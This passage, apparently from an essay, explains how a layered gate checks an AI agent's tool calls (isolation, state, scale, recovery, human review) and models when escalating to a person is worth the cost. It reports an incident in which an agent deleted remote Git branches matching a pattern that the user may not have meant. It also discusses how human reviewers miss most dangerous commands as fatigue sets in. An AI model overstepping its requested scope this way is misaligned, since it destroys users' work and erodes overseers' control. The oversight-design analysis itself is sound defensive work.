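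A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value. Additional rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by 20% but caught nothing that any group of three models had let through. An organization would have to measure the whole gate to know whether a new check was worthwhile.

In Yang's test, every check examined every action, and any one could stop it. In the layered gate, a call that the isolation check clears never reaches a model. A wrong clearance is final, so the isolation check should rely on limits that the operating system enforces, not on a label. In return, the gate stops fewer harmless calls. Two independent checks that each block 5% of harmless calls will together block 9.75% when either can stop a call. In the layered gate, a failed recovery or scale check only sends the call to review, which can still approve it.

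### Five calls

Two of the calls below have the label "read" and two have the label "delete", but the gate handles all of them differently.

| Call | Label | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Read | Isolation | Runs |
| Read a patient's medical record | Read | State, scale and session history | Runs for one permitted record, and restricts later messages |
| Delete one file that has a snapshot | Delete | Recovery path | Runs |
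| Delete a remote Git branch | Delete | State and scale, then often review | Runs if the user named the branch and its work exists elsewhere |
| Email a customer | Send | Review | Waits as a draft until approved |

When the agent reads the project file, the sandbox prevents the read from changing anything and keeps the agent from contacting unapproved servers. The gate allows the read and notes the file in the session record. If the file contains passwords, the note should include that.

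Isolation doesn't help with the medical record, because the database is outside the sandbox. The state check looks up whether this user may see this patient's record, and whether the hospital allows the text to go to the company that runs the model. Reading the record changes nothing, so there is nothing to restore. The scale check allows a request for one record but sends a request for 4,000 to a person. After the read, the session check holds any outgoing message that might contain the patient's details.

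For the file with a snapshot, the gate confirms that the path leads to one ordinary file, that the snapshot contains its current version, and that the agent can't delete the snapshot. It also checks how long the snapshot will last. The deletion then runs without a prompt. The gate still gets the eighth harmful delete wrong unless someone has recorded which programs read the folder.

Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only local branches. The layered gate would compare each branch with the main one. If the main branch contains all of its commits, the deletion removes only a name. If not, the gate can first save the commits and record the last one, so that a single command can recreate the branch. But deleting the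 branch may still close a colleague's open proposal, so branches that the agent selected by pattern should go to review. The reviewer should see the list of branches and their owners as well as the command.

The email can't be taken back once sent, so it always goes to review. A model can approve it if the user specified the recipient and the purpose, and if the draft contains nothing from other customers' records. Otherwise a person decides. The right decision also depends on the user, since some want to see every email and others have already approved routine ones. When Chen, Hu and Wang left such preferences out of their model's training, its accuracy on cases involving those preferences fell from 87.5% to 74.3%.

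### When to interrupt a person

The last check needs a rule for when a call is worth a person's time. Let p be the probability that the call does harm, H the cost of that harm, and c the cost of an interruption. The gate should interrupt when:

- p × H > c

Suppose an interruption costs $2 of someone's time and a mistaken email costs $200 in apologies and refunds. The threshold is p = 2/200, or 1%. An email with a 0.5% chance of being wrong has an expected cost of $1 and should go out, while one with a 3% chance has an expected cost of $6 and should wait for a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves an equivalent result, that an agent which knows its chance of being right should hand over the decision when that chance is below 1 − c/H, here 99%. Consistently overestimating or underestimating the chance raises the expected cost.

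A recovery path lowers H. If restoring a deleted file costs $5, the threshold for that deletion rises to 40%, and the gate will rarely interrupt anyone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an irreversible step removes options, so asking for help is most useful just before one.

The simple rule assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the expected loss from the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of review. If a reviewer catches a share r of harmful calls and never refuses a good one, an interruption is worthwhile only when r × p × H > c. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which would raise the threshold for the email from 1% to 5.9%. After 50 prompts they caught about 5%, which would raise it to 20%.

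Each interruption makes later ones less useful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this by making the reviewer less reliable as requests accumulate, so the best threshold depends on how many requests the gate has already sent. If a person can review only 20 calls a day, the gate should select the 20 where review helps most, rather than the first 20 that cross a threshold.

Mistakes that build on one another are a reason to review more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supposes that an agent takes a share a of its actions without review, and that the expected harm of each one, h, grows as a rises:

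- cost per action = (1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + β × a)

β measures how strongly errors spread. If h is a third of c, the simple rule would have a person review no actions. But with β at about 1.28, the cost is lowest when a is 0.78, so a person should review roughly one action in five.

### A rare, irreversible loss

Suppose a call could destroy a company's only database, at a cost of $5 million. If an interruption still costs $2 and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the gate should interrupt when the probability of destruction is above one in 2.5 million. At a probability of one in a million, the expected loss is $5 and the gate should interrupt, but at one in ten million the expected loss is 50 cents and the call should run. No reviewing model can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below the threshold would take about 7.5 million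 similar calls, even if none of them caused an accident.

The rule can also give an unacceptable answer when the probability is known. At one in ten million, a company whose agents make a million such calls a year has an expected annual loss of $500,000, while interrupting every call would cost $2 million. Under the rule, the company would not interrupt any calls, which leaves it with a 9.5% chance each year of losing its database. A large firm might be able to treat that as an ordinary expense, but a small one might not survive the first loss, so expected loss is a poor guide for it.

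Reducing the possible loss works better than refining the estimate of its probability. A backup that the agent's credentials can't reach might cut the cost of the deletion to $10,000. The threshold would then be one in 5,000, a rate that a company could measure. The company could also withhold permission to delete the database, so that the call fails even if the gate allows it. Backups don't help when medical records leak, so a hospital may prefer a fixed rule that agents need a person's approval to send records outside, however small the estimated risk. This rule again relies on a coarse category, and it will stop some harmless messages.
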